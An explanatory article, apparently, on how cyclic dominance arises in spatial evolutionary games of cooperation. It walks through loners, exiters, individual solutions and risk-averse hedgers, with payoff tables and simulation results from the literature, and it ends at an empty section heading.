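# How reward, punishment, exclusion and hedging change cyclic dynamics in evolutionary games of cooperation

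## What is a spatial evolutionary game, and what does a cycle among strategies mean?

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population. Each individual carries one strategy, collects a payoff from games with others, and sometimes copies another individual's strategy, more readily if the other earns more. Unlike classical game theory, which analyzes the choices of perfectly rational players, it does not require players to be perfectly rational. The theory took shape in biology in the early 1980s. In biology, the payoff represents offspring and copying represents inheritance; social scientists use the same models for habits and norms.

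In a spatial evolutionary game, the players sit on the nodes of a network, most often a square grid, and they play with and copy only their neighbours. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* surveys the field for physicists, who took it up because a grid of players copying their neighbours behaves much like a grid of interacting particles and can be studied with the same computer methods.

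### The two games

Most of this work concerns cooperation, for which the simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns a reward R, and if both defect, each earns P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns S, where T > R > P > S. A player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

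Lattice studies often use a stripped-down version, the weak prisoner's dilemma, which Martin Nowak and Robert May proposed in the early 1990s and Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, took over. It has one parameter, the temptation b, which is greater than 1:

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | b | 0 |

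The dilemma is "weak" because cooperating and defecting both earn nothing against a defector (the right-hand column), so defecting brings a gain only against a cooperator.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of G players either puts 1 into a common pool (a cooperator, C) or puts in nothing (a defector, D). The pool then grows by a factor r, the synergy factor, and all G members share it equally, defectors included. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, write the payoffs as

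Π_C = r(N_C + 1)/G − 1

Π_D = r N_C/G

where N_C counts the cooperators among the other members of the group. Subtracting one line from the other shows that, in the same company, a defector earns 1 − r/G more than a cooperator. Take a group of five with r = 3 and two other cooperators: a cooperator ends up with 0.8 and a defector with 1.2. Yet if all five cooperate each earns 2, and if nobody does each earns 0. The dilemma lasts as long as r lies between 1 and G.

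### The lattice and the copying rule

On the square lattice, every player has four nearest neighbours, and the edges wrap round so that nobody sits at a border. Each player and its four neighbours form a group of five. A player also belongs to the four groups centred on its neighbours, so it plays five public goods games, and its payoff is the sum of all five. That payoff depends on the player itself and the twelve others within two steps of it.

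The simulation runs as a long series of single encounters. The program picks a player x at random, then one of x's neighbours, y, and works out both payoffs. Player y adopts the strategy of x with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(Π_y − Π_x)/K])

Physicists call this the Fermi rule, after a function of the same shape in their field. The constant K measures noise, meaning mistakes, poor information or anything else that weakens the link between payoff and imitation. When K is close to zero, y copies x only if x earns more. When K is very large, y copies x with a probability of about 0.5, whatever their payoffs. At K = 0.5, the usual choice for groups of five, y copies a neighbour who is one unit ahead with probability 0.88 and one who is one unit behind with probability 0.12.

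On a grid of L × L players, L² such encounters make one Monte Carlo step, which gives each player one chance on average to pass on its strategy. Perc and colleagues use grids of 400 to 7,200 players on a side and run them for a thousand to a million steps. Because players only copy existing strategies, a strategy that has died out cannot return, so the size of the grid and the starting arrangement matter more than one might expect.

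### What the lattice does for cooperators

The natural comparison is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If such a population is very large, the replicator equation describes it:

dx_i/dt = x_i(π_i − π̄)

Here x_i is the share of strategy i, π_i is its average payoff and π̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. In the public goods game, the sign of the difference 1 − r/G determines the outcome. Everybody ends up defecting when r < G and cooperating when r > G, so the threshold for groups of five is r = 5. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperators in a well-mixed population die out at every b above 1 and every level of noise.

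On the lattice, at K = 0.5, cooperators survive without any help once r exceeds about 3.74, and they eliminate defectors above about 5.49. Between the two values, both strategies persist. The survival of cooperators below r = G is called network reciprocity. To see where it comes from, suppose a straight border separates a region of cooperators from a region of defectors. A cooperator on the border has other cooperators behind it and beside it, and earns a total of 3.6r − 5 from its five groups. The defector facing it earns 1.4r, so the cooperator earns more once r exceeds about 2.3.

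However, borders do not stay straight. Szabó and Tőke explain that in the prisoner's dilemma without noise, cooperators can advance along straight borders while defectors gain along ragged ones, and that random copying destroys the straight borders. This is probably the main reason cooperators need an r of 3.74 rather than 2.3 to survive.

The lattice also helps some defectors survive between r = 5 and r = 5.49, where everyone in a well-mixed population would cooperate. A single defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4r, while each of its neighbours earns 4.6r − 5, because the defector contributes nothing to two of the neighbour's five groups. The defector earns more than its neighbours until r reaches about 8.3, but it loses part of this payoff as soon as a neighbour copies it, so defectors die out at an r well below 8.3.

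Both thresholds belong to one noise level. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, mapped survival against r and K together. For groups of five, the r that cooperators need falls steadily as the noise goes to zero. For games between pairs, some intermediate noise suits cooperators best. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, found the same for the weak prisoner's dilemma on the square lattice: the highest temptation that cooperators can withstand peaks near K = 0.32 and drops to 1 at both extremes of noise. Even at the peak it is only about 1.1, so the lattice alone gives cooperators very little room in that game. (Szabó and Tőke's own thresholds are much higher, but in their model each player also plays against itself.)

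Nobody has derived 3.74 or 5.49 analytically. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews the mathematical results, and almost all the exact ones apply to the limit of weak selection, where payoffs barely influence copying. In that limit, a population of N players soon becomes all C or all D almost by chance, and researchers calculate whether a single cooperator takes over with probability greater than 1/N, the value under pure chance. In a well-known result, each player has k neighbours and can give a neighbour a benefit b at a cost c, and cooperation needs b/c > k under one particular updating rule. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) gives critical synergy factors for any network, again under weak selection. At ordinary noise levels there is no efficient method of this kind, and researchers rely on simulation.

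The results usually appear as a phase diagram. A phase is the set of strategies that survive in the long run, so the two-strategy game has three phases along the r axis: D, then C+D, then C. Adding strategies adds parameters, so the diagram may have r on one axis and the size of a fine on the other, with each region labelled by its surviving strategies. At a continuous transition between regions, the share of a strategy shrinks smoothly to zero as the parameter nears the boundary. Both transitions in the two-strategy game are of this type. At a discontinuous transition, the shares jump. Typically each phase could persist on its own, and the boundary marks the point where one begins to displace the other. Perc and colleagues show a case in which a mixture of three strategies takes over the whole grid at r = 2.80, while a different mixture of four strategies does so at r = 2.81.

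### Cyclic dominance

With three strategies, there may be no overall winner. X, Y and Z are in cyclic dominance when X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, where "beats" means that one strategy, on balance, takes over sites held by the other. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar example, but such cycles also occur in nature. Some bacteria make a toxin and resist it, others only resist it, and others do neither. Toxin producers beat the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain beats the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain beats the toxin producers because making the toxin also slows growth. The three mating strategies of male side-blotched lizards form another cycle.

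Modellers usually write the cycle into the rules of ecological models, but in games of cooperation it has to emerge from payoffs and copying. The following sections examine whether a cycle emerges with each third strategy.

A cycle among strategies need not make their overall shares oscillate. In the simplest lattice version of rock-paper-scissors, each site keeps changing strategy, but neighbouring regions are out of step, so their changes average out and the three shares settle at one third each. In an infinite well-mixed population with the same rules, there are no separate regions to average over, and the shares circle the balanced point forever. In a finite one, chance pushes the circles outward until only one strategy is left, after a time that grows in proportion to the population size (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014, *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*).

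A worked example shows where the balanced point lies. Let X beat Y at rate p, Y beat Z at rate q, and Z beat X at rate s. In a well-mixed population the shares x, y and z then change as

dx/dt = x(py − sz)

dy/dt = y(qz − px)

dz/dt = z(sx − qy)

The shares stop changing when py = sz, qz = px and sx = qy, which gives X:Y:Z = q:s:p. If all three rates equal 1, each strategy holds a third. If p doubles, so that X beats Y twice as fast, the shares of X, Y and Z become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. X loses share because a stronger X reduces Y, which had kept Z in check, so Z, which beats X, spreads. In general, each strategy's share is proportional to the rate at which the strategy it beats invades the third.

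These equations are a borderline case in which the cycles neither grow nor shrink. With other payoffs, they can do either. For three strategies under the replicator equation, *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) compares two products. The first multiplies the rates at which each strategy grows when it is rare among players of the strategy it beats. The second multiplies the rates at which each strategy declines when it is rare among players of the strategy that beats it. If the first product is larger, the population settles into a steady mixture. If the second is larger, the swings keep widening, and each strategy in turn makes up nearly the whole population for longer and longer. In the worked example both products equal pqs.

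### Survival of the weakest

In the same example, a strategy gains by becoming worse at invading. If p is halved instead of doubled, X's share grows from 1/3 to 2/5, Y's share is also 2/5, and Z's falls to 1/5. Kei-ichi Tainaka found this effect in the 1990s in a model of voters with three candidates, where publicity for one candidate helps the rival who beats him. It is now known as survival of the weakest.

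Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2019), in *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations*, weakened one of three species on grids of 1,000 by 1,000 sites. When every site was occupied, the species' simulated shares were close to those given by the well-mixed formula, and the weakened species was always the most common. Its lead was largest over the species that preys on it. When a beaten individual left an empty site, the formula fitted less well, and under mild weakening the species that the weakest one preys on was slightly more common than the weakest. On small grids, the weakest species was not always the most likely to survive.

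When chance eliminates two of three cyclically competing species, the weakest is the most likely survivor in well-mixed populations above about a hundred individuals, according to the calculations in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (2008). Its chance of surviving approaches certainty as the population grows. In very small populations, the most likely survivor is the species that takes part in the fewest interactions. *Mobility and asymmetry effects in one-dimensional rock-paper-scissors games* (2010) reports that the tendency for the weakest to survive is less strict when the players are arranged in a line. In the lattice model of *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025), where individuals can starve, a species that is too weak causes its predator to die out, followed by everything else. At least one laboratory experiment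 supports survival of the weakest. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) engineered three strains of *E. coli* to attack one another in a loop, and the weakest came to dominate.

All of these models set the invasion rates by hand. *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea in a game where the rates come from payoffs. A cooperator (C) gives up 0.1 to give its partner 1, and a defector (D) gives nothing. With these values, cooperators die out when only these two strategies are on the lattice. The third strategy, T, is a form of Tit-for-Tat that gives nothing to defectors, 1.5 times the normal donation to cooperators, and an adjustable amount to other T players. When T players give one another the normal amount, a cycle forms: D beats C, C beats T and T beats D, and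 all three persist. When they give one another only a tenth of that amount, T is at its weakest, losing quickly to C and gaining only slowly on D, yet it takes over the entire lattice.

T takes over in two stages. First, C wipes out T wherever the two meet, which breaks the loop and leaves C exposed to D. C then disappears, and the few isolated clusters of T that never met a cooperator spread slowly through the defectors, because no remaining strategy can beat them. Wang and colleagues show that this does not happen in a well-mixed population, where T cannot be isolated. In the three-rate example, by contrast, the weakened strategy only gains share and the loop continues. T's takeover is also a poor outcome for cooperation, since two T players earn 0.09 each from an encounter, against 0.9 each for two ordinary cooperators.

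In games of cooperation, the three-rate formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Invasion rates in these games depend on payoffs and on which strategies are neighbors, so they shift as the spatial pattern shifts. The formula still explains, for instance, why a higher temptation to defect can leave fewer defectors once players may also abstain.

The rule is specific to loops of three. For four species in a ring, the simulations in *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) suggest a broader rule, that the prey of the weakest species' prey is the least likely to survive. In a loop of three, that species is the weakest one's predator, so the broader rule reduces to the original.

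Loops of four strategies also behave differently from loops of three. Murdie, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities*, compared three and four species under strong competition in a well-mixed model. Three species take turns dominating, each for longer than the one before, but four do not. If W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, then W and Y do not harm each other, and each eliminates the species that beats the other. Such a pair is an alliance, a mixture that can resist invaders its members could not resist alone. X and Z form a rival alliance, and the starting numbers decide which pair wins. So a population will not necessarily cycle just because each strategy beats the next.

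### The second-order free-rider

Several of the strategies discussed later are cooperators who give up some of their payoff to punish defectors, reward other cooperators or exclude defectors. Plain cooperators can exploit them as second-order free-riders, who contribute to the common pool and benefit from the better behaviour that sanctions bring about, but do not help to fund the sanctions. A second-order free-rider earns more than a neighbouring punisher whenever there are defectors to punish, so by copying alone punishers should give way to plain cooperators, and plain cooperators to defectors. Perc and colleagues note that researchers widely regard this as one of the greatest obstacles to stable punishment and reward. It also seems to complete a cycle in which punishers beat defectors, defectors beat cooperators and cooperators beat punishers. Whether it does depends on how punishers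 fund the punishment. Punishers who lose payoff only for each defector they meet earn exactly as much as plain cooperators once the defectors are gone, so neither strategy then beats the other.

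## How does the option to stay out of the game create a cycle?

A cycle can arise without any sanctions, even when nobody can tell who defected. In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) changed the public goods game only by letting players decline to take part. A loner (L) stays out and receives a small fixed payoff σ, which is more than each member of a group of defectors gets (0) and less than each member of a group of cooperators gets (r − 1). Players have their strategies before the groups form, so they cannot adjust them to the other members.

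### How abstention removes the dilemma

Suppose that G players receive an invitation, n of them take part, and n_C of these n are cooperators. The payoffs are

Π_D = r n_C/n

Π_C = r n_C/n − 1

Π_L = σ

A player who turns out to be the only participant cannot play and also receives σ. Only participants share the pool, so a contributed unit returns r/n to its giver, and this return grows as more players stay away. At r = 3 it changes as follows:

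| Participants | Return on a contributed unit | Net effect on the giver |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

A player loses 0.4 by contributing in a group of five but gains 0.5 in a group of two, whatever the partner does, so there is no dilemma in the smaller group.

Yet in any mixed group, a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator has contributed. Cooperators can still earn more on average, because their own contributions increase what their groups share. In pairs with r = 3, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn nothing, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. If half the participants cooperate and pairs form at random, cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. Statisticians call this reversal between groups and totals Simpson's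 paradox.

### The loop

Each step of the cycle follows from these payoffs. With r = 3, σ = 1 and G = 5:

- D beats C when there are few loners. Nearly all groups have five members, and a player who contributes loses 0.4 by it.
- L beats D when there are few cooperators. The pool is almost empty, so defectors earn close to 0 and loners earn 1.
- C beats L when nearly everyone abstains. A participant rarely finds more than one partner, and two cooperators who meet earn 2 each. As participants multiply, the groups grow and defecting pays again.

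Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, worked out the replicator equation for this game in full. If z is the share of loners in the population, a defector's average advantage over a cooperator is

F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(G−1) − (r/G)(1 − z^G)/(1 − z)

This is the average of 1 − r/n over all the groups of two or more that a willing player may be placed in. Without loners it equals 1 − r/G, the defector's advantage in the ordinary game. For r = 3 and G = 5, it reaches zero when about 46% of the population are loners. A willing player's group then has just over three members on average. This fits the rule of thumb in EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that cooperation is advantageous once the typical group is smaller than r.

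Whether loners spread depends on f, the share of cooperators among participants. Each contributed unit adds r − 1 to the group's total, so participants earn (r − 1)f on average. Loners spread when this average is below their own payoff σ, which here happens when fewer than half of the participants cooperate.

Together the two conditions make the population cycle. When there are few loners and mostly cooperators, defectors increase relative to cooperators. Once fewer than half of the participants cooperate, loners begin to spread. When loners exceed 46% of the population, cooperators increase relative to defectors. Once more than half of the participants cooperate again, loners decline, the groups grow, and the process starts over. The population circles forever around an equilibrium of about 27% cooperators, 27% defectors and 46% loners, and the size of the loops depends on where it began.

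All this requires r > 2. The smallest group that can play has two members, so if r is 2 or less, contributors never get back more from their own contribution than they put in. The population then has brief bursts of cooperation, but returns to all loners after each one.

Cooperators make up σ/(r − 1) of the participants, both at the balanced point and on average over a cycle. Making the public good more productive therefore lowers their share of participants. With σ = 1, raising r from 3 to 4 cuts it from a half to a third. Raising σ, the payoff for staying out, replaces some defectors with cooperators at the balanced point but leaves the share of loners unchanged, because F(z) does not contain σ.

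However, averaged over time, all three strategies earn exactly σ, the same as if everyone had stayed out of the game. That is still better than the 0 that everyone earns in the compulsory game. The title refers to the "Red Queen" because the strategies keep cycling without any long-run gain over staying out, much as she has to run to stay in the same place in Lewis Carroll's story.

### Which parts of the result are robust

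The endless circling is a special feature of the replicator equation, and Hauert and colleagues describe their model as highly degenerate, so they also tried other rules for how players change strategy. When 5,000 simulated players always copied a randomly met individual who earned more, the three shares settled into regular oscillations. When players switched to whichever strategy was best against the current population, the oscillations died away and left a steady mixture. The shares cycled in the same direction under every rule, but the swings differed in size and in how long they lasted.

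Chance also affects the cycle in a finite population. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, assumed that new strategies appear so rarely that one strategy has always taken over the population before the next newcomer arrives, and that players copy only those who earn at least as much. A single defector then always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single loner always takes over a population of defectors. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with and earns σ like everyone else, so it disappears half the time. If a loner copies it first, the two cooperators go on to take over. A newcomer is therefore half as likely to take over from loners as from cooperators or defectors, so the population spends half its time as loners, a quarter as cooperators and a quarter as defectors. These fractions do not depend on r or σ as long as the cycle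 holds. Without loners, the population would spend nearly all its time defecting.

Experimenters have also looked for the cycle among human volunteers, a subject for a later section.

### Loners on the lattice

Cooperators on a grid can survive by clustering, even without loners. Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, tested whether loners still matter there, using a square lattice with groups of five, σ = 1 and low noise (K = 0.1). To save computing time, they counted only each player's payoff from the group centred on that player, so their thresholds are not comparable with the 3.74 and 5.49 of the previous section. In their two-strategy game, cooperators need r > 4.526 to survive.

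With loners in the game, the phases along the r axis are:

| Synergy factor | Surviving strategies |
|---|---|
| r < 2 | L |
| 2 < r < 4.6005 | C+D+L |
| r > 4.6005 | C+D |

Across most of the middle range, cooperators would die out if everyone had to play. Loners therefore lower the threshold for cooperation from 4.526 to 2, or 1 + σ, below which even a group of only cooperators earns less than loners do. In the middle range, small clusters of defectors spread into areas of cooperators, loners replace the defectors, and cooperators then replace the loners. The pattern keeps changing, but the overall share of each strategy stays steady.

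The two boundaries are different. As r rises towards 4.6005, cooperators withstand defectors more easily, until loners have no territory left to invade. The share of loners shrinks smoothly, in proportion to (4.6005 − r)^0.58. This exponent is characteristic of directed percolation, a broad class of transitions in which something that spreads by contact, like an infection, can no longer sustain itself. The extinction of cooperators in the two-strategy game belongs to the same class, even though it leaves a uniform field of defectors, while the extinction of loners leaves a shifting mixture of cooperators and defectors.

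As r decreases towards 2, the defectors' share falls linearly to zero. Cooperators and loners approach equal shares, in patches whose size grows roughly as 1/(r − 2). At r = 2, a group of cooperators earns the same as loners, so neither has an advantage, and the patches behave much like regions of opposite magnetisation in the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. Below 2, only loners survive, so the cooperators' share drops abruptly from about half to zero.

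When r is near 2, a few defectors sustain this pattern. On a small grid they can die out by chance, and cooperators then take over the entire grid. Szabó and Hauert used grids of up to 2,000 players on a side, and near the boundary they had to prepare the starting arrangement carefully.

In their original 2002 study, Hauert and colleagues also put the game on a lattice, with groups of up to nine, and found the same travelling waves. At low values of r, the population's average payoff was lower than σ, so the players would have been better off if the public good had not been on offer.

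### The same option in games between pairs

A prisoner's dilemma has only two players, so abstention cannot shrink the group to a size at which cooperation pays. Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, added loners to the weak prisoner's dilemma all the same. When either player is a loner, both receive σ:

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner abstains |
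|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 | σ |
| Defect | b | 0 | σ |
| Abstain | σ | σ | σ |

In a well-mixed population, defectors earn more on average than cooperators as long as any cooperators remain, no matter how many loners there are. Cooperators therefore always decline relative to defectors, loners replace the defectors, and eventually everyone abstains.

The outcome is different on the square lattice. With σ = 0.3 and K = 0.1, loners die out below b = 1.0262 because there are too few defectors to sustain them. Above that value, all three strategies persist. Szabó and Fáth state that cooperators survive at any temptation b when loners are present, but die out without them when b is much above 1.1.

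The cycle arises where patches of different strategies meet. As Szabó and Fáth point out, the payoff table alone does not contain it. On a straight border between cooperators and loners, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.3, while a loner earns 1.2. On a straight border between defectors and loners, a defector earns 0.3 and a loner 1.2. Defectors also do badly on straight borders with cooperators, but a single defector inside a patch of cooperators earns 4b while its neighbours earn 3, so it spreads.

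Raising the temptation b leads to more loners and fewer defectors, even though b appears only in the defectors' payoff. The three-rate formula in the previous section predicts this result.

Whether the whole population oscillates depends on the structure of the network. Szabó and Hauert repeated the simulations on random networks in which every player still had four neighbours. The shares of cooperators, defectors and loners were steady up to b = 1.485, but above that they rose and fell together across the whole network. At a b of about 1.8, the swings became so large that a strategy died out even among a million players, and 87% of runs ended with only loners and 13% with only defectors. No such swings appear on the lattice. On both kinds of network, the average payoff is higher than the loner's income, whereas in the well-mixed public goods game the long-run average exactly equals that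 income.

Researchers still build on this table. For example, *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) uses the general prisoner's dilemma with the same loner payoffs and adds prior commitments and incentives.

### What if the partner of an absent player gets nothing?

When a loner refuses to play, its partner also receives σ. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), "exiters" instead collect the fixed payoff (again σ here) and leave the partner with nothing, as when a researcher abandons a joint project for another one.

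In a well-mixed population everybody exits, as with loners, however small the positive payoff for exiting. Cooperators could take over only when Shen and colleagues also let players meet repeatedly or know one another's reputations, and only if the cooperators' starting share was larger than σ.

A cycle again appears on the lattice over much of the parameter range. At K = 0.1 and a temptation above about 1.04, defectors win if the exit payoff σ is zero or negative. For positive σ up to roughly 0.5, all three strategies persist, with exiters beating defectors, defectors beating cooperators and cooperators beating exiters. Above about 0.52, only exiters survive.

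Only cooperators survive in a narrow range of σ between the values that produce the cycle and those that leave only exiters. At b = 1.4 this range runs from σ ≈ 0.49 to 0.52. Exiters become so numerous that they eliminate the defectors, while a few small clusters of cooperators survive and later replace the exiters across the whole grid. If σ is a little higher, the cooperators die out before the defectors do and only exiters remain. The range widens when temptation is very high. Above b ≈ 1.9 it starts at σ ≈ 0.30, because a strong temptation drives players out of the game and leaves the defectors with nobody to exploit.

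The payoff a loner gives its partner affects how far the cycle extends, although Shen and colleagues' conclusion that it is practically irrelevant holds for whether the cycle exists. A cooperator at the corner of a square block has two cooperating neighbours and two who have opted out. If those two are exiters, the cooperator earns 2 and an exiter earns 4σ, so blocks begin to erode at the corners once σ passes 0.5, close to the boundary in the simulations. If they are loners, the cooperator earns 2 + 2σ, which is more than a loner's 4σ for every σ below 1. Consistent with this, simulations in *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2020) show that the cycle with loners persists at σ = 0.85 on the same lattice, with the same noise and a temptation of 1.1.

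Network structure mattered as much for exiters as for loners. On random networks with four neighbours per player, the swings sometimes wiped out the exiters, and defectors then took over even though the payoff for exiting was 0.30 to 0.35. These networks had only about 5,000 players, so the outcome may be partly a finite-size effect. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many neighbours, all three strategies could coexist without any cycle. The hubs mostly cooperated, and the poorly connected players switched between defecting and exiting.

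### Making one strategy reluctant to change

Szolnoki and Chen's main experiment is a more direct test because it disturbs the loop and shows which strategy gains. In the voluntary prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, they chose one strategy and multiplied the probability that its players would copy another by a factor between 0 and 1. These players therefore kept their strategy for longer, whichever alternative they met.

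One might expect the stubborn strategy to become more common. In fact the strategy that beats it did:

| Players reluctant to change | Strategy that gains |
|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defectors |
| Defectors | Loners |
| Loners | Cooperators |

This is another case of survival of the weakest, since reluctant cooperators slow the defectors' invasion. The match is not trivial, because copying in this game runs in both directions. Cooperators sometimes copy loners, and reluctance hinders that too. The net direction of each invasion still determined the result. Szolnoki and Chen found the same pattern in two other models, in which some players hid their defection or paid for information about their partners.

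The effect lasts only while the three strategies cycle. When σ was low and defectors were reluctant, or σ was high and loners were reluctant, the lattice left the three-strategy phase and the predicted gain disappeared. With very reluctant cooperators at σ = 0.85, loners died out, and cooperators and defectors coexisted at a temptation that is normally too high for coexistence.

### When the alternative is a private solution

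Some people who opt out of a joint effort solve the problem for themselves rather than settle for a modest income elsewhere. For example, a household may move away from a flood-prone coast and contribute nothing to sea defences. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (Takesue, 2025) models this option, which many participants had chosen in earlier laboratory experiments.

In his game, a solved problem is worth b to a player. Two cooperators share the work and get b − c each. A cooperator whose partner does not help does all the work and gets b − 2c, which is negative. A player with an individual solution (I) gets b − c_I regardless of the partner, where c_I is more than c and less than b. With b = 1.9, c = 1 and c_I = 1.5, two cooperators earn 0.9 each, a player with an individual solution earns 0.4, and a cooperator left alone loses 0.1.

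That loss is the main difference in the payoffs. If two cooperators earn 1 each and a player who opts out earns σ, the three models compare as follows:

| Encounter | Loner model | Exiter model | Individual-solution model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets a player who opted out | σ | 0 | a loss |
| Defector meets a player who opted out | σ | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperator meets a defector | 0 | 0 | a loss |

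Takesue also let players switch to a randomly chosen strategy, typically with a probability of one in 10,000 per update. Such mutations can bring back a strategy that has died out.

In a well-mixed population, everyone adopts the individual solution, and the same happens on the lattice when its cost is low. When its cost is higher, the three strategies coexist on the lattice through the same cycle as before, with individual solvers (I) in place of loners (L). At b = 1.9, cooperators never exceeded 23% of the population.

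Takesue then varied the payoffs separately. Without mutations, a larger loss to an exploited cooperator could help cooperation. At a temptation of 1.6, cooperators took over the entire grid from σ ≈ 0.46 when the loss was zero. When the loss was 0.16, they sometimes took over from σ ≈ 0.18 and did so in every run at σ = 0.38. However, mutations reversed these takeovers, even at a probability of one in 100 million. A defector appeared inside a cluster of cooperators and spread, players with individual solutions replaced the defectors, and in many cases cooperation fell from 100% to zero.

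The word "hinderance" in the title fits low temptation better than high temptation. When the temptation b is 1.6, cooperators on a lattice would die out even without the individual solution. When b is 1.02 and an exploited cooperator loses nothing, cooperators and defectors can coexist on their own, but an individual solution worth more than about half the payoff of mutual cooperation displaces them both.

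The mutation result also matters for the strip of pure cooperation in the exit model, which depends on defectors disappearing completely. Takesue's game becomes the exit game when the loss is zero, and rare mutations broke up the all-cooperator state in that case too. The cycle was the most robust way for cooperators to survive in his simulations, because it does not depend on defectors disappearing.

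The side effects of opting out can also matter when the model includes punishers. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) reports that punishers dominate over a wider range of r when opting out benefits both the players who stay out and the public good.

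## What do risk-averse hedgers change?

A loner avoids exploitation by staying out of the game, but also gives up the gains from cooperation. *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2020) adds a fourth strategy, the hedger (H), which stays in the game. A hedger pays a hedging cost α to learn its partner's strategy, then cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. This rule resembles Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the partner's last move, but a hedger doesn't need a first round to find out whom it faces.

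### The payoffs

Each row gives what the player in the first column earns:

| Player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner abstains | Partner hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (C) | 1 | 0 | σ | 1 |
| Defector (D) | b | 0 | σ | 0 |
| Loner (L) | σ | σ | σ | σ |
| Hedger (H) | 1 − α | −α | σ | 1 − α |

Without hedgers, this game is the voluntary prisoner's dilemma of the previous section. The important new payoff is the 0 that a defector earns from a hedger, compared with the b it earns from a cooperator.

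The bottom right entry assumes that hedgers treat one another as cooperators. Two hedgers who each wait to match the other could just as consistently both defect. Each would then earn −α, a cluster of hedgers would earn less than the defectors around it, and the results below would no longer hold.

Guo and colleagues simulated the four strategies on a square lattice, where each player had four neighbours and updated its strategy by the Fermi copying rule. They fixed σ at 0.3 and the noise K at 0.1, and varied the temptation b from 1 to 2 and the hedging cost α from 0 to 0.4. Raising α above 0.4 did not change the behaviour qualitatively. The grids had 200 to 1,500 players on a side, and each run lasted 50,000 steps.

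### How the loop works

Take b = 1.5 and α = 0.05, and put a single player of one strategy into a large area of another:

- A lone defector among cooperators earns 6 against its neighbours' 3 and spreads, as in the loner game.
- A lone defector among hedgers earns 0. Each neighbouring hedger earns 0.95 from three other hedgers and loses 0.05 on the defector, which makes 2.8. The defector soon becomes a hedger.
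- A lone cooperator among hedgers earns 4, and its neighbours earn 3.8. The cooperator spreads, though more slowly, because a hedger copies it with probability 0.88 and the reverse happens with probability 0.12.

Defectors beat cooperators, hedgers beat defectors, and cooperators beat hedgers. Where there are no defectors nearby, a cooperator earns 4α more than a hedger, whatever the shape of the border between them. Here α is the payoff a hedger gives up for information, and as it falls, the cooperator's advantage shrinks. At α = 0.01, a cooperator replaces a hedger with probability 0.60, and a hedger replaces a cooperator with probability 0.40. At α = 0 the two probabilities are equal.

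The defectors' share in this loop is proportional to the rate at which cooperators invade hedgers, by the three-rate formula from the first section. When hedging lowers a hedger's payoff only slightly, that invasion is slower, so few defectors should remain, even though a defector's payoff does not depend on α.

Unlike loners, hedgers are at a disadvantage when isolated. A lone hedger surrounded by defectors earns −4α, less than the defectors do. Two adjacent hedgers earn 1 − 4α each, which is more than the defectors earn as long as α is below 0.25. The table compares loners and hedgers in four positions at b = 1.5. Each cell gives the total payoff of the loner or hedger, followed by that of the defector next to it.

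| Position | Loner | Hedger, α = 0.05 | Hedger, α = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone among defectors | 1.2 against 0.3 | −0.2 against 0 | −1.6 against 0 |
| One of an adjacent pair among defectors | 1.2 against 0.3 | 0.8 against 0 | −0.6 against 0 |
| On a straight border with defectors | 1.2 against 0.3 | 2.8 against 0 | 1.4 against 0 |
| On a straight border, facing a defector that also exploits one cooperator | 1.2 against 1.8 | 2.8 against 1.5 | 1.4 against 1.5 |

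A single surviving loner can spread again anywhere among defectors, but it loses to a defector that still has a cooperator to exploit. When the information cost is low, hedgers can displace that kind of defector too, provided they have other hedgers behind them. When the cost is high, they lose this advantage, and a surviving pair of hedgers cannot spread again.

### Which loop wins

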